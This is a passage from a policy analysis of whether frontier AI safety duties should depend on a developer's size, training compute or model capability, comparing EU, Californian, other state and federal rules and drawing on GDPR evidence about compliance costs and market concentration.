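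Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million was within the €150 million turnover limit for a small mid-cap, so whether it qualifies would depend on its headcount. If its revenue doubles again this year, it will probably exceed the limit. Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, the Chinese developers whose models come closest to the frontier, haven't signed the Code, so the concessions don't apply to them. Article 55 still applies if they offer a systemic-risk model in the EU, because the Act covers providers outside the Union, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out.

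The size limits identify companies with few staff and low sales, but such companies may still be able to afford safety work. The clearest match is Safe Superintelligence, at least while it had the roughly 20 staff it had in spring 2025. An SME has to meet only one of the two financial limits, so a company with so few staff and no turnover qualifies however much money it holds. (The EU also counts the staff and finances of closely linked companies, which could change the result for a start-up with a very large shareholder.) If Safe Superintelligence put a frontier model on the EU market and signed the Code while it was still that small, one director could oversee its risks, even with billions in the bank.

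The drafters warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computation threshold within a few years, and some of those will belong to small companies whose models are well behind the best. The Commission could respond by offering small providers more concessions. It could instead narrow the definition of systemic risk, as the drafters recommended, which would help developer C without excusing developer B.

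### The opt-out that disappeared

The drafters considered a much larger concession and then dropped it. In the third draft, from March 2025, they called for simpler ways for SMEs and start-ups to comply where appropriate, and described these companies as having "fewer financial resources than those at the frontier of AI development". That description fits developer C better than developer B, which is at the frontier but lacks the resources.

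One measure in the draft required model evaluations to be as rigorous as work in leading scientific journals or at major machine learning conferences, according to ACT | The App Association, a trade group that campaigns for small technology companies. An SME that lacked the expertise or money to meet this standard could depart from it if it notified the AI Office and they agreed on an alternative.

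ACT objected, although the opt-out was meant to help the companies it represents. It pointed out that many SMEs don't have lawyers to negotiate with a regulator, that the draft gave no example of an acceptable alternative, and that case-by-case decisions by the AI Office, which was still hiring staff, would be unpredictable. It asked for duties tiered by size and capacity, along with templates, checklists and fixed deadlines for the office to respond.

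The criticism of the procedure was fair, because a start-up couldn't have known what testing to budget for until the negotiation was over, and the companies best at negotiating might have won the lightest tests. But the proposed remedy has a bigger problem. If tiers based on size applied to testing, they would have allowed weaker tests of a dangerous model because few people worked on it, without an official looking at the model first. The opt-out at least let the AI Office refuse.

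The final *Code of Practice* has neither the opt-out nor the tiers. Every signatory must meet the same standard of rigour, which requires tests that measure what they are meant to measure, give evaluators information about the model's behaviour outside the test, and produce similar results when someone else repeats them. This definition is clearer than a comparison with journals. Small providers can no longer propose an easier standard, and their only gain is possible support from the AI Office in working with outside evaluators.

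The final text gives companies of all sizes one way to go without outside evaluators. A provider can rely on its own tests if it searches early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still finds nobody suitable. It must explain this in its Model Report and allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could help a small company if evaluators turn it down because they are busy with larger clients. It is less clear whether it would help a company that found suitable evaluators but couldn't pay them, since it covers failing to appoint anyone despite a proper search.

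### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU had a chance to do more for small model providers in 2026, when it simplified the AI Act through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The package took effect on July 27 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). One aim was to help companies that outgrow the definition of an SME and suddenly face the rules for large enterprises, so lawmakers added small mid-caps to the Act and gave them several advantages that SMEs already had.

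Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the main ones:

- simplified technical documentation, which the bodies that certify products must accept;
- quality management in proportion to the company's size;
- priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under official supervision;
- lower caps on fines.

The first two apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. A small provider can run a simpler quality management system, but it must still keep the degree of rigour and level of protection needed for its product to comply with the Act.

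The advantages hardly apply to general-purpose models. The European Union's only change to the articles on those models concerns how the Commission assesses and monitors codes of practice. Article 55 and the article on fines for model providers are unchanged. Lawmakers also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, but gave model providers no extra time. ACT | The App Association (2026) welcomed most of the package but listed "No parallel relief for GPAI [general-purpose AI] obligations" among its disappointments. The safety chapter of the Code had already treated small mid-caps like SMEs since 2025, a year before the Act mentioned them.

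The European Union also stated in the Omnibus that codes of practice don't grant a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators would assume that a company following the Code complied with the Act. CSET had described the Code in 2025 as offering one. Signing the Code still reduces paperwork and legal uncertainty, according to the European Commission, but a small provider that uses every concession in it has no guarantee that the AI Office will find its safety work adequate.

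Under the new caps on fines, the law treats models and products very differently. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million might sell a chatbot built on its own model. If the chatbot breaks the Act's transparency rules, for example by not telling users that they are talking to a machine, the maximum fine is now €3 million. If the company fails to assess whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the maximum is still €15 million.

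## Should duties depend on a developer's size, its training compute or its models' capabilities?

If the aim is to prevent serious harm, duties should depend mainly on what a developer's models can do. Training compute is a useful early warning because a developer can estimate it before there is a model to test. Size is easy for officials to track but a poor guide to danger. But California and New York reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small company with one of the world's best models escapes most of them.

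### Four kinds of trigger

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorts triggers for duties by whether they measure the developer, the cost of building a model, the model itself or its impact. Other areas of law already use similar triggers. American employers with ten or fewer staff don't have to keep certain records of workplace injuries, which works like a developer-level trigger. A laboratory test determines whether a children's product meets the limit on lead. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, a measure of impact.

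The report recommends choosing the measure that fits the rule's purpose. Headcount or revenue makes sense in a rule meant to protect start-ups, while a rule against misuse of a dangerous capability should use tests of that capability. The choice also depends on when the developer learns the figure, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. If they can't, companies decide for themselves whether the rule applies to them. The report warns that such a rule may achieve little, citing an earlier AI rule in New York.

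| Trigger | When the developer knows | How to game it | Whom it wrongly catches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size (revenue, staff or total spending) | Before training | Split the company, or pay a smaller one to train the model | Big companies in other industries that only dabble in AI | Small developers with dangerous models |
| Training computation | Before training, roughly | Learn from a stronger model, or use more computation when running the model | Inefficient developers with weak models | Efficient developers with strong models |
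| Capability | Mostly after training | Avoid testing | Developers whose models do well on tests but can't do much harm in practice | Specialised models that do badly on general tests |
| Impact (such as number of users) | After release | Publish the weights and don't count users | Popular, harmless models | Dangerous models with few users |

### The case for regulating large companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make a detailed case for basing duties on a developer's size. They suggest that the rules could, for example, cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

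They argue that much of the risk comes from how a company behaves, so testing one model at a time would miss it. A developer might let a foreign state steal a training technique, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might run dozens of small models as a team that is more dangerous than any one of them. It might also combine a skilled AI agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology with a weaker model that has it.

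Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. Governments can approve drugs one by one because a manufacturer's later actions don't usually make a drug riskier once it has left the factory. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, which is one reason governments supervise the whole bank. A widely used AI system also needs constant monitoring, because attackers keep finding new ways to misuse it.

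They also argue that a size trigger would be more convenient. Models change much faster than the list of companies that build the best ones, so lawmakers would need to update the trigger less often. Officials wouldn't have to decide when an updated model counts as new, because they could require each large company to report at regular intervals. A high spending threshold would also spare start-ups and let officials concentrate on the five to ten American companies at the frontier.

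A developer could try to stay under the threshold by dividing its research budget among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat linked companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few developers. Their argument seems right when the companies are subsidiaries.

The argument about company behaviour is convincing, but it supports company-wide duties more than it supports a size trigger. A law could cover developer B because of its model and then require B, like A, to vet its staff and protect its training techniques. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers could combine a model-based trigger with company-wide duties, and call this a possible step towards their own proposal. The remaining argument for a size trigger is that it is simpler and cheaper to run.

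A size trigger is simple, but B falls outside it. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing in July 2025, admit that such a trigger may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to companies well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer to this. This spread has started, at least in hacking, since Z.ai released GLM-5.3 a year later.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises against generic size triggers, partly because they can cover big companies from other industries. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger avoids that problem because it is based on spending on advanced AI research, and a supermarket chain, for example, spends little on that.

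Research spending is also a better measure than revenue for a company such as Safe Superintelligence, which raised billions of dollars before it had anything to sell. A revenue trigger wouldn't apply until the company started selling, but a $1 billion research trigger would apply as soon as it spent that much in a year.

### Training computation

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. This threshold relies on scaling laws, the observation that models tend to improve predictably as developers use more computation to train them. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, explain that Article 51 of the AI Act counts the cumulative computation used in training. The Commission can change the threshold as technology develops.

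Training compute is a practical trigger for duties because established methods exist for measuring it, developers can estimate it before they start training, and the companies that run data centres may be able to check it. But a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways at once.

As chips get cheaper, more companies can train models above a fixed compute threshold. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball warns that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover smaller companies that may be unable to comply. The EU Code of Practice's drafters shared this worry, expecting hundreds of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years.

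Published counts don't yet show such a flood. Pistillo and Villalobos found about 20 models above the line at the end of 2024. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS counted about 18 in May 2026, three of them above 10^26. However, both counts use Epoch AI's estimates, which depend on what outsiders can work out about each model. In 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan couldn't say whether OpenAI's o1 and o3 had passed 10^26. The true number is probably higher, so the lack of growth in these counts is weak evidence that the drafters were wrong.

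Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers build strong models below the compute threshold. Ball put the improvement in efficiency at about 400 per cent a year. If that means developers need a quarter as much computation each year, a model that takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train today would take 1.25 × 10^25 next year and about 3 × 10^24 the year after. That is well below the EU's threshold, but the model would be just as dangerous. Over time, the threshold could cover more developers like C and miss more like B.

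Developers can also get below the line on purpose. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate how much training computation three methods save:

| Method | Saving in training computation |
|---|---|
| Reusing a model, for example through distillation | Up to about 10 times |
| Enlarging a trained model instead of starting again | 20–76 per cent |
| Using 100 to 1,000 times more computation when the model answers | About 100 times |

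They want regulators to allow for these savings. A distilled model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could then count as having used up to 2 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold. But regulators would need to know that the developer had used distillation, and the American and Chinese governments couldn't agree on that in September 2026.

One of their estimates already looks out of date. They found that fine-tuning, further training on specially prepared data, improves a language model by only about 2 per cent once it uses 14.4 per cent as much computation as the original training. Yet Z.ai attributed all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model.

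Even an honest developer may not know what to count as training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs, the computation used to create artificial training data, or learning that continues after release. It is also unclear what to do when a developer uses a model above the threshold to find a more efficient design, then uses that design to train a second model below the threshold. If states answer these questions differently, the same model could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another.

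The EU doesn't rely on training compute alone. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, and may consider its test results or whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to risky models below the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives similar advice, concluding that compute triggers work best as an easily applied first filter. The threshold can then be set low, because wrongly flagging C would only lead to a closer look at its model.

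### Capability

A capability-based rule could apply to models no more than a year behind the best, the limit Brundage and colleagues use to define the frontier. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly defines frontier models as those that outperform all models that have been widely available for at least 12 months. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were within a year of the best when they came out, so a one-year limit would have covered them regardless of their developers' finances.

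The main difficulty with basing duties on capabilities is that a developer can't be sure what a model can do until it has trained and tested it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous abilities may appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. How serious this is depends on the duty. An outside evaluation before release can wait until the developer has its own test results, but security is needed before training ends, because a thief could copy a nearly finished model. However, a company trying to match the world's best models knows its aim in advance and can secure the weights in case it succeeds.

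A capability trigger may also discourage testing. If a developer will face expensive duties once it finds that its model can help make a pathogen, it has a reason not to check. This problem is worse for triggers that name specific dangerous skills than for the general benchmarks that Brundage and colleagues use. Outsiders can run those benchmarks themselves once a model is public, and developers usually want customers to see good results.

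Brundage and colleagues suggest several triggers, any one of which would be enough for duties to apply, to catch specialised models that general benchmarks miss. One trigger would be based on general ability and the others on specific areas of risk. They also suggest letting expert regulators quickly exempt developers caught by mistake.

A limit of one year behind the best model has another weakness, because the best models keep improving. A model released in summer 2027 that only matched Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would be more than a year behind and outside the definition, but it could still find the same kinds of software flaws. Defenders might or might not have fixed many of those flaws by then, and the definition doesn't take that into account. A fixed test of hacking ability would avoid this weakness but would have the measurement problems described above.

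The number of systems that count as frontier also depends on the pace of progress. More will qualify if general scores rise quickly, but Brundage and colleagues warn that very few will if scores barely rise for a year.

Timing is a much smaller problem for safety ratings than for laws. Raters mostly judge models that are already public, so they can look up the test results first, as the Future of Life Institute does when it chooses companies for its index.

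Impact triggers take effect even later, because nobody can count a model's users before release. If anyone can download the model, its developer may never know how many people use it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that such triggers are more promising for harms that grow with use, such as unfair decisions about jobs or benefits. They are much less suitable for stopping an attack that one person could carry out.

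### California's SB 53

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, bases developers' duties on both training compute and company size. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning, is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has additional duties.

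The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators from September of that year, sets out the duties:

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one, and review it every year |
| Report on each new model | Publish basic facts, such as intended uses, supported languages and restrictions | Summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and any role for outside evaluators |
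| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No extra duty |
| Models used inside the company | No duty | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Whistleblowers | Don't retaliate against staff who report serious dangers | Set up an anonymous reporting channel |
| Honesty | Don't mislead people about catastrophic risk | Don't mislead people about following the framework |

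The size trigger mostly excuses small companies from writing and publishing, which cost much less than a human uplift trial or protection against state hackers. The law doesn't set a standard for testing or require outside evaluation. A large developer only has to explain its approach to both and then do what it promised. A company of 150 people could do most of that, particularly if its promises were modest.

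The legislature added the size trigger late. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. One of his objections was that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. SB 53's definition originally used computation alone, according to the same committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The committee then proposed a revenue test of $100 million to avoid overburdening start-ups, and legislators later raised it to $500 million to answer the bill's opponents. Newsom signed the bill, which puts fewer duties on small developers, despite his earlier concern about small models.

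The increase could delay the heavier duties by three years for a developer like Z.ai. Suppose Z.ai trained a model above the compute line and its revenue kept doubling each year from $105 million in 2025. The heavier duties would have applied from 2026 with a $100 million test, but would apply only from 2029 with a $500 million test, after revenue reached $840 million in 2028.

Legislators also removed a safeguard against overlooking risks from small developers. The July version would have required California's attorney general to alert legislators promptly if developers with few resources, or well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. It would also have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and recommends changes, but only the legislature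 can make them. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.

In *More on SB 53*, Chilson argues that the law's revenue-based exemption contradicts its purpose, because a model's danger has nothing to do with its developer's revenue. If training a model with 10^26 FLOP is risky, it is just as risky when a start-up does it. Chilson isn't asking California to regulate start-ups, and thinks the law's costs outweigh its benefits for companies of every size.

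That complaint seems right. The best defence of the exemption, which Chilson acknowledges, is that compliance is expensive and sparing small companies may help them compete with large ones. But this is a reason to accept some risk, and doesn't show that the risk is lower. The legislature came close to admitting this in a finding that Chilson quotes, where it noted that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require new legislation. That possibility is much less remote after GLM-5.3.

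Still, removing the revenue test would probably change little, because the compute test already leaves out most small developers. The three models that CSIS counted above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 came from xAI and OpenAI. A small company that distils a stronger model or trains efficiently may never reach that threshold. It would then have no duties under SB 53, not even to report a serious incident. To cover developer B, California would have to change the compute test as well.

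Chilson also notes that SB 53 counts revenue from the whole business. About 9,100 American companies, including banks, hospitals and retailers, had sales above $500 million in 2024, and any of them would be a large frontier developer if it trained a big enough model. Few are likely to, since licensing someone else's model is cheaper. A rich company could also pay an independent start-up to do the training, and counting affiliates' revenue would not cover that arrangement as it would if a subsidiary trained the model.

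It is harder to tell whether the law covers companies that adapt other people's models. Chilson reads it as placing no duties on them, but a reader of the article pointed out that the compute total seems to include the original training run. On that reading, a start-up that made small changes to a very large downloadable model could become a frontier developer while spending almost nothing.

### New York and Illinois

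New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). An early version of New York's RAISE Act covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost at least $100 million to train. For distilled models, the cost threshold was $5 million. CSIS thinks DeepSeek's R1 prompted the lower threshold, and that legislators probably dropped it because it would have missed small, powerful models made without distillation. The final version uses the same test as SB 53.

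The second line had a weakness, but removing it left New York with no trigger aimed at cheap, capable models. It would have been better to cover such models regardless of how developers made them.

Illinois's SB 315 requires only large developers to get a yearly outside audit. Even a basic audit costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so being exempt is worth more to a small company in Illinois than in California. The exemption is also more dangerous there, because outside auditors are more likely than a company's own staff to notice poor testing.

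A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would cover a developer that spent over $5 million on computing for a model and over $100 million on computing for all its models in the past 12 months. The first threshold is low enough to include cheap models, and the second is meant to reflect the many experiments behind them. That would make it harder for a developer to avoid the law by citing only the cost of a final training run.

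### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic, which would have duties under almost any of these rules, proposed in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) that thresholds combine computation, cost, test performance, revenue and research spending. Its example thresholds were about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending.

A year later, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed a more definite test. It would cover developers that build models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

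The new test fixes some problems with SB 53. Counting only AI revenue exempts a bank with a small AI department, and the research test could cover a company that has billions to spend but no product. The compute threshold is also a tenth of SB 53's. But the test would still miss a developer that builds an excellent model cheaply. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may need less compute in future and that it may then make sense to add a capability threshold. Given the models Z.ai and Moonshot released that summer, there is a good case for adding one now.

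David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has the opposite worry. In October 2026 he said that a bill written by Anthropic would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), which links that reach to a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. His criticism would be fair if the threshold were based on compute alone. It is much weaker against the test Anthropic published in June, because a start-up would also need $500 million in AI revenue or a $1 billion research budget to be covered.

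### The bills in Congress

Congress is considering several triggers too. The original FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in July 2026, would have set requirements that vary with the developer's size, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it.

Two newer bills place more weight on the model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the MONITOR Act would require official approval before a company could release an advanced model. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before companies used or released them, and officials could limit how fast a developer increases its capabilities or the resources it puts into them. The definition of a frontier developer will matter as much as these powers, because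 even a strict approval system would not cover B's model if the definition left B out.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so a developer's duties could have different triggers at state and federal level. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. A small company that counts as a frontier developer has less than a month to find an auditor and the money to pay for one.

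### What happens to developers A, B and C

The main triggers give very different results for the three hypothetical developers. Suppose they have these figures:

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Among the best | As capable as A's | Far behind |
| Annual revenue, all from AI | $10 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
| Annual AI research spending | $5 billion | $300 million | $100 million |
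| Annual computing bill for all models | $2 billion | $200 million | $60 million |
| Computation used to train its best model | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |

B needs less computation than A because it has learned from other companies' models and methods. C uses its computation badly. If "far behind" means more than a year, the rules apply as follows:

| Rule or proposal | Trigger | A | B | C |
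|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Covered | Covered, unless its model proves not to pose systemic risk |
| SB 53 and RAISE, heavier duties | Over 10^26 FLOP and $500 million revenue | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Over $1 billion in AI research spending | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Over 10^25 FLOP, plus $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion research spending | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
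| Michigan's bill | Over $5 million for a model and $100 million for all models | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Brundage and colleagues | No more than a year behind the best | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

The EU's rule covers both dangerous models, but it also initially presumes that C's weak model is covered. The American state laws and the rules from Anthropic and from Ball and Ramakrishnan exempt C, but they also exempt B. Only the last two rules in the table, Michigan's and the capability trigger, cover B and exempt C. Michigan's does so by chance, since it would have covered C too if C had wasted $200 million on computing. A capability trigger would still have exempted C.

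These results depend on B being efficient. If B had used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, it would be a frontier developer under California law, but not a large one. It would have to report serious incidents and publish a short account of its model, including which languages the model supports. It wouldn't have to disclose whether anyone had checked if the model could help make a biological weapon.

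## Do standards that ignore size entrench the largest companies?

Standards that ignore size can entrench the largest companies, but the effect on companies that train frontier models is probably small. Training costs those companies far more than compliance does, and American state laws already excuse smaller developers from the heavier duties. A fixed compliance cost is a greater threat to companies that cheaply adapt existing models. A safety rating imposes no duty, so it can entrench incumbents only if customers, insurers or lawmakers act on it, and there is no known documented case of this.

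### The charge and the people who make it

Critics of uniform standards argue that compliance has large fixed costs, which take a bigger share of a small company's revenue and so deter people from starting one. They also argue that large companies help write the standards and model them on what they already do. These claims are stronger together, because a law requiring a $10 million safety programme that an incumbent already runs would add nothing to the incumbent's costs, while a newcomer would have to spend the full $10 million.

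Critics call the result regulatory capture, in which a dominant company shapes regulation until it protects incumbents instead of the public. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* considers this likely if lawmakers adopt the kind of rules Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for.

The best-organised critic is the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In *The Little Tech Agenda*, its founders, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), called bad government policy the biggest threat to technology start-ups, which they named "Little Tech". A year later, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) made the case about AI models in particular in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, predicting that steep compliance costs would lead to "a more concentrated AI market and fewer choices for consumers".

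In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, Appenzeller, who invests in AI start-ups for the firm, describes a typical one as seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a legal background. He says writing an impact report would slow them down substantially because they would have to hire someone or pay an outside firm, whereas Meta or Google could assign many lawyers to it. But he also says some very small teams raise more than $100 million. Such a team is short of people and time more than money, and could buy much of the help it needs.

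a16z also complains about who writes the rules. It says founders rarely have time to fly to Washington or Sacramento and can't afford lobbyists to go for them. It describes AI policy as a case of "baptists and bootleggers". The phrase comes from American bans on selling alcohol, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported because they profited from illegal sales. a16z sees advocacy groups as sincere in warning of disaster but suspects some of their funders of wanting less competition. Fortune (2023) reported an earlier, similar claim by Marc Andreessen, who said on a podcast that bad-faith actors had co-opted legitimate calls for AI regulation.

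In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, repeated the accusation after Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments and independent audits on November 30, 2026. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote in a post (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

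Some supporters of regulation share the worry. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) called President Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Who stands to gain

Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI while he advised the president, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Sacks replied that he had sold holdings worth hundreds of millions of dollars at a cost to himself, and that the government's ethics office had approved the arrangement.

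The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, counts at least 142 AI companies in which Andreessen Horowitz has invested. They include OpenAI and xAI, and Marc Andreessen sits on Meta's board, so the firm profits from large developers as well as small ones. A critic writing for Tech Policy Press dismisses the "Little Tech" label as window dressing for the firm's portfolio. Anthropic has an even more obvious interest. Its annualized revenue was $65 billion in August 2026, and rules that slowed its competitors could be very valuable to it.

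However, the companies' size doesn't always determine which side they lobby on. Fortune (2025) reported that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a $100 million network of political committees in 2025 to support politicians friendly to AI and oppose those who might hold it back. Bloomberg's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported that Andreessen and Horowitz later put $25 million into it. OpenAI and Google also joined the firm in lobbying for an executive order against state AI laws. Andreessen said it would be "a startup killer" if all 50 states passed their own. If those laws had mainly protected OpenAI and Google from start-ups, the two companies would have had little reason to fight them.

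That is only weak evidence, since a company might oppose 50 sets of state rules and still welcome a single federal one that suited it. By November 2026 OpenAI was asking for shared limits on the most capable systems. Motives are also a poor guide to a rule's effects, because a rule Anthropic proposed could shut out a start-up or prevent an attack whether the company acted from sincere concern or greed.

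### What happened after GDPR

The best evidence on fixed compliance costs comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that regulators began to enforce on May 25, 2018. It applies to companies of every size that handle EU residents' personal data, so it is a fairly good test of a rule that ignores company size.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising, hosting and audience measurement. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites, appearing as a user in France, and recorded which suppliers each site connected to. They measured how many suppliers the websites used and how concentrated the market was among the largest suppliers.

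| | One week after enforcement began | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of all suppliers | Down 15% | Back to its earlier level |
| Concentration among all suppliers | Up 17% | Back to its earlier level |
| Use of advertising suppliers | Down 24% | Down 6% |
| Concentration among advertising suppliers | Up 25.3% | Up 6.3% |

Websites dropped small suppliers more readily than large ones, and Google and Facebook gained most in relative terms. Three-quarters of the fall in use came within two days of the deadline, so the law almost certainly caused it. The recovery is harder to interpret. Websites may have gone back to their old suppliers because regulators issued few fines in 2018 and none in this industry until the end of 2020. Use of these services had also been growing for years, which could have hidden a lasting effect. The effect did last in advertising, the category regulators examined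 most closely, which suggests that stricter enforcement would have helped the largest companies for longer.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found a bigger change among phone apps. Using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019, it concluded that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave and cut the arrival of new ones by half. Many apps that disappear are no great loss, but the number of new apps that went on to succeed also fell by more than 40 per cent, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. Janßen and colleagues used an economic model to estimate that, in the long run, the law reduced the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third, not counting the value of the extra privacy.

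Average costs look modest beside these figures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies estimating that technology companies' profits fell by 2.1 per cent, and that production costs rose by between 0.1 and 0.6 per cent for companies that cut back on storing data. But it describes the unequal effect as the more robust finding: small companies bore the cost, while large ones benefited from the concentration that followed.

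Interviews suggest why. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) describes a study in which 12 practitioners thought compliance was reasonable for large organisations but risked alienating small ones without the resources to cope. In another, researchers found that 15 British start-ups often misdirected their efforts to comply. A small company may therefore spend money on the wrong things, as well as spending a larger share of its revenue on compliance.

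Unlike some other studies of the law, *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found no large change in how the tracking of app users in the UK was distributed among outside companies. The market was highly concentrated, but many small tracking companies survived by specialising in mobile advertising and perhaps by offering app makers better deals. A small company with a good niche can evidently survive under a demanding law, at least if regulators enforce it lightly.

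### How far the lesson carries over to AI

GDPR affected industries that are cheap to enter. One person can write an app in a few weekends, so a few thousand euros of legal work might double the cost. Training a frontier model is so expensive that the same legal work would make no noticeable difference, and even a serious safety programme would add only a small percentage to the cost.

Investors will back a new company if its chance of success, multiplied by what it would then be worth, exceeds its cost. The lowest chance they can accept is therefore the cost divided by the prize. Here is what a $10 million safety programme would do to two invented start-ups:

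| | Training a new model | Adapting an existing one |
|---|---|---|
| Cost without the programme | $200 million | $20 million |
| Value if it succeeds | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Lowest acceptable chance of success without the programme | 20% | 20% |
| Lowest acceptable chance with it | 21% | 30% |

Very few projects would fall between 20 and 21 per cent, so the programme would stop hardly anyone from training a new model, though it would stop many more companies from adapting an existing one. The GDPR studies are therefore a poor guide to competition among developers like Anthropic and OpenAI, but a better one to competition among the much larger number of companies that build on downloadable models.

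Sacks's latest argument about these companies is that fixed costs suit a lab whose product is a single family of models, but not the many small custom models that businesses now use. His point about cost holds if every custom model needs its own audit. At $300,000 each, the lowest price that Brundage and colleagues give, fifty audits would cost at least $15 million. But this is an objection to auditing weak models, most of which a standard based on risk would exempt. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about some small models, particularly those that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

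GDPR also favoured large companies by restricting the sharing of personal data between companies, because Google and Facebook collect plenty of their own. Johnson and colleagues found that concentration rose mainly among suppliers that use personal data, so part of the increase probably came from that restriction and not from the cost of complying. Safety rules, such as a duty to test a model for dangerous skills, don't give large companies a comparable advantage.

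Large companies are also less likely to leave a regulated market. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that companies are more willing to pay fixed compliance costs in a market where they earn more revenue, so an industry of a few big companies will tend to stay in the EU and comply. A small foreign developer may decide that its few European customers don't bring in enough revenue to justify those costs. European customers would then have fewer suppliers, even if no developer had gone out of business.

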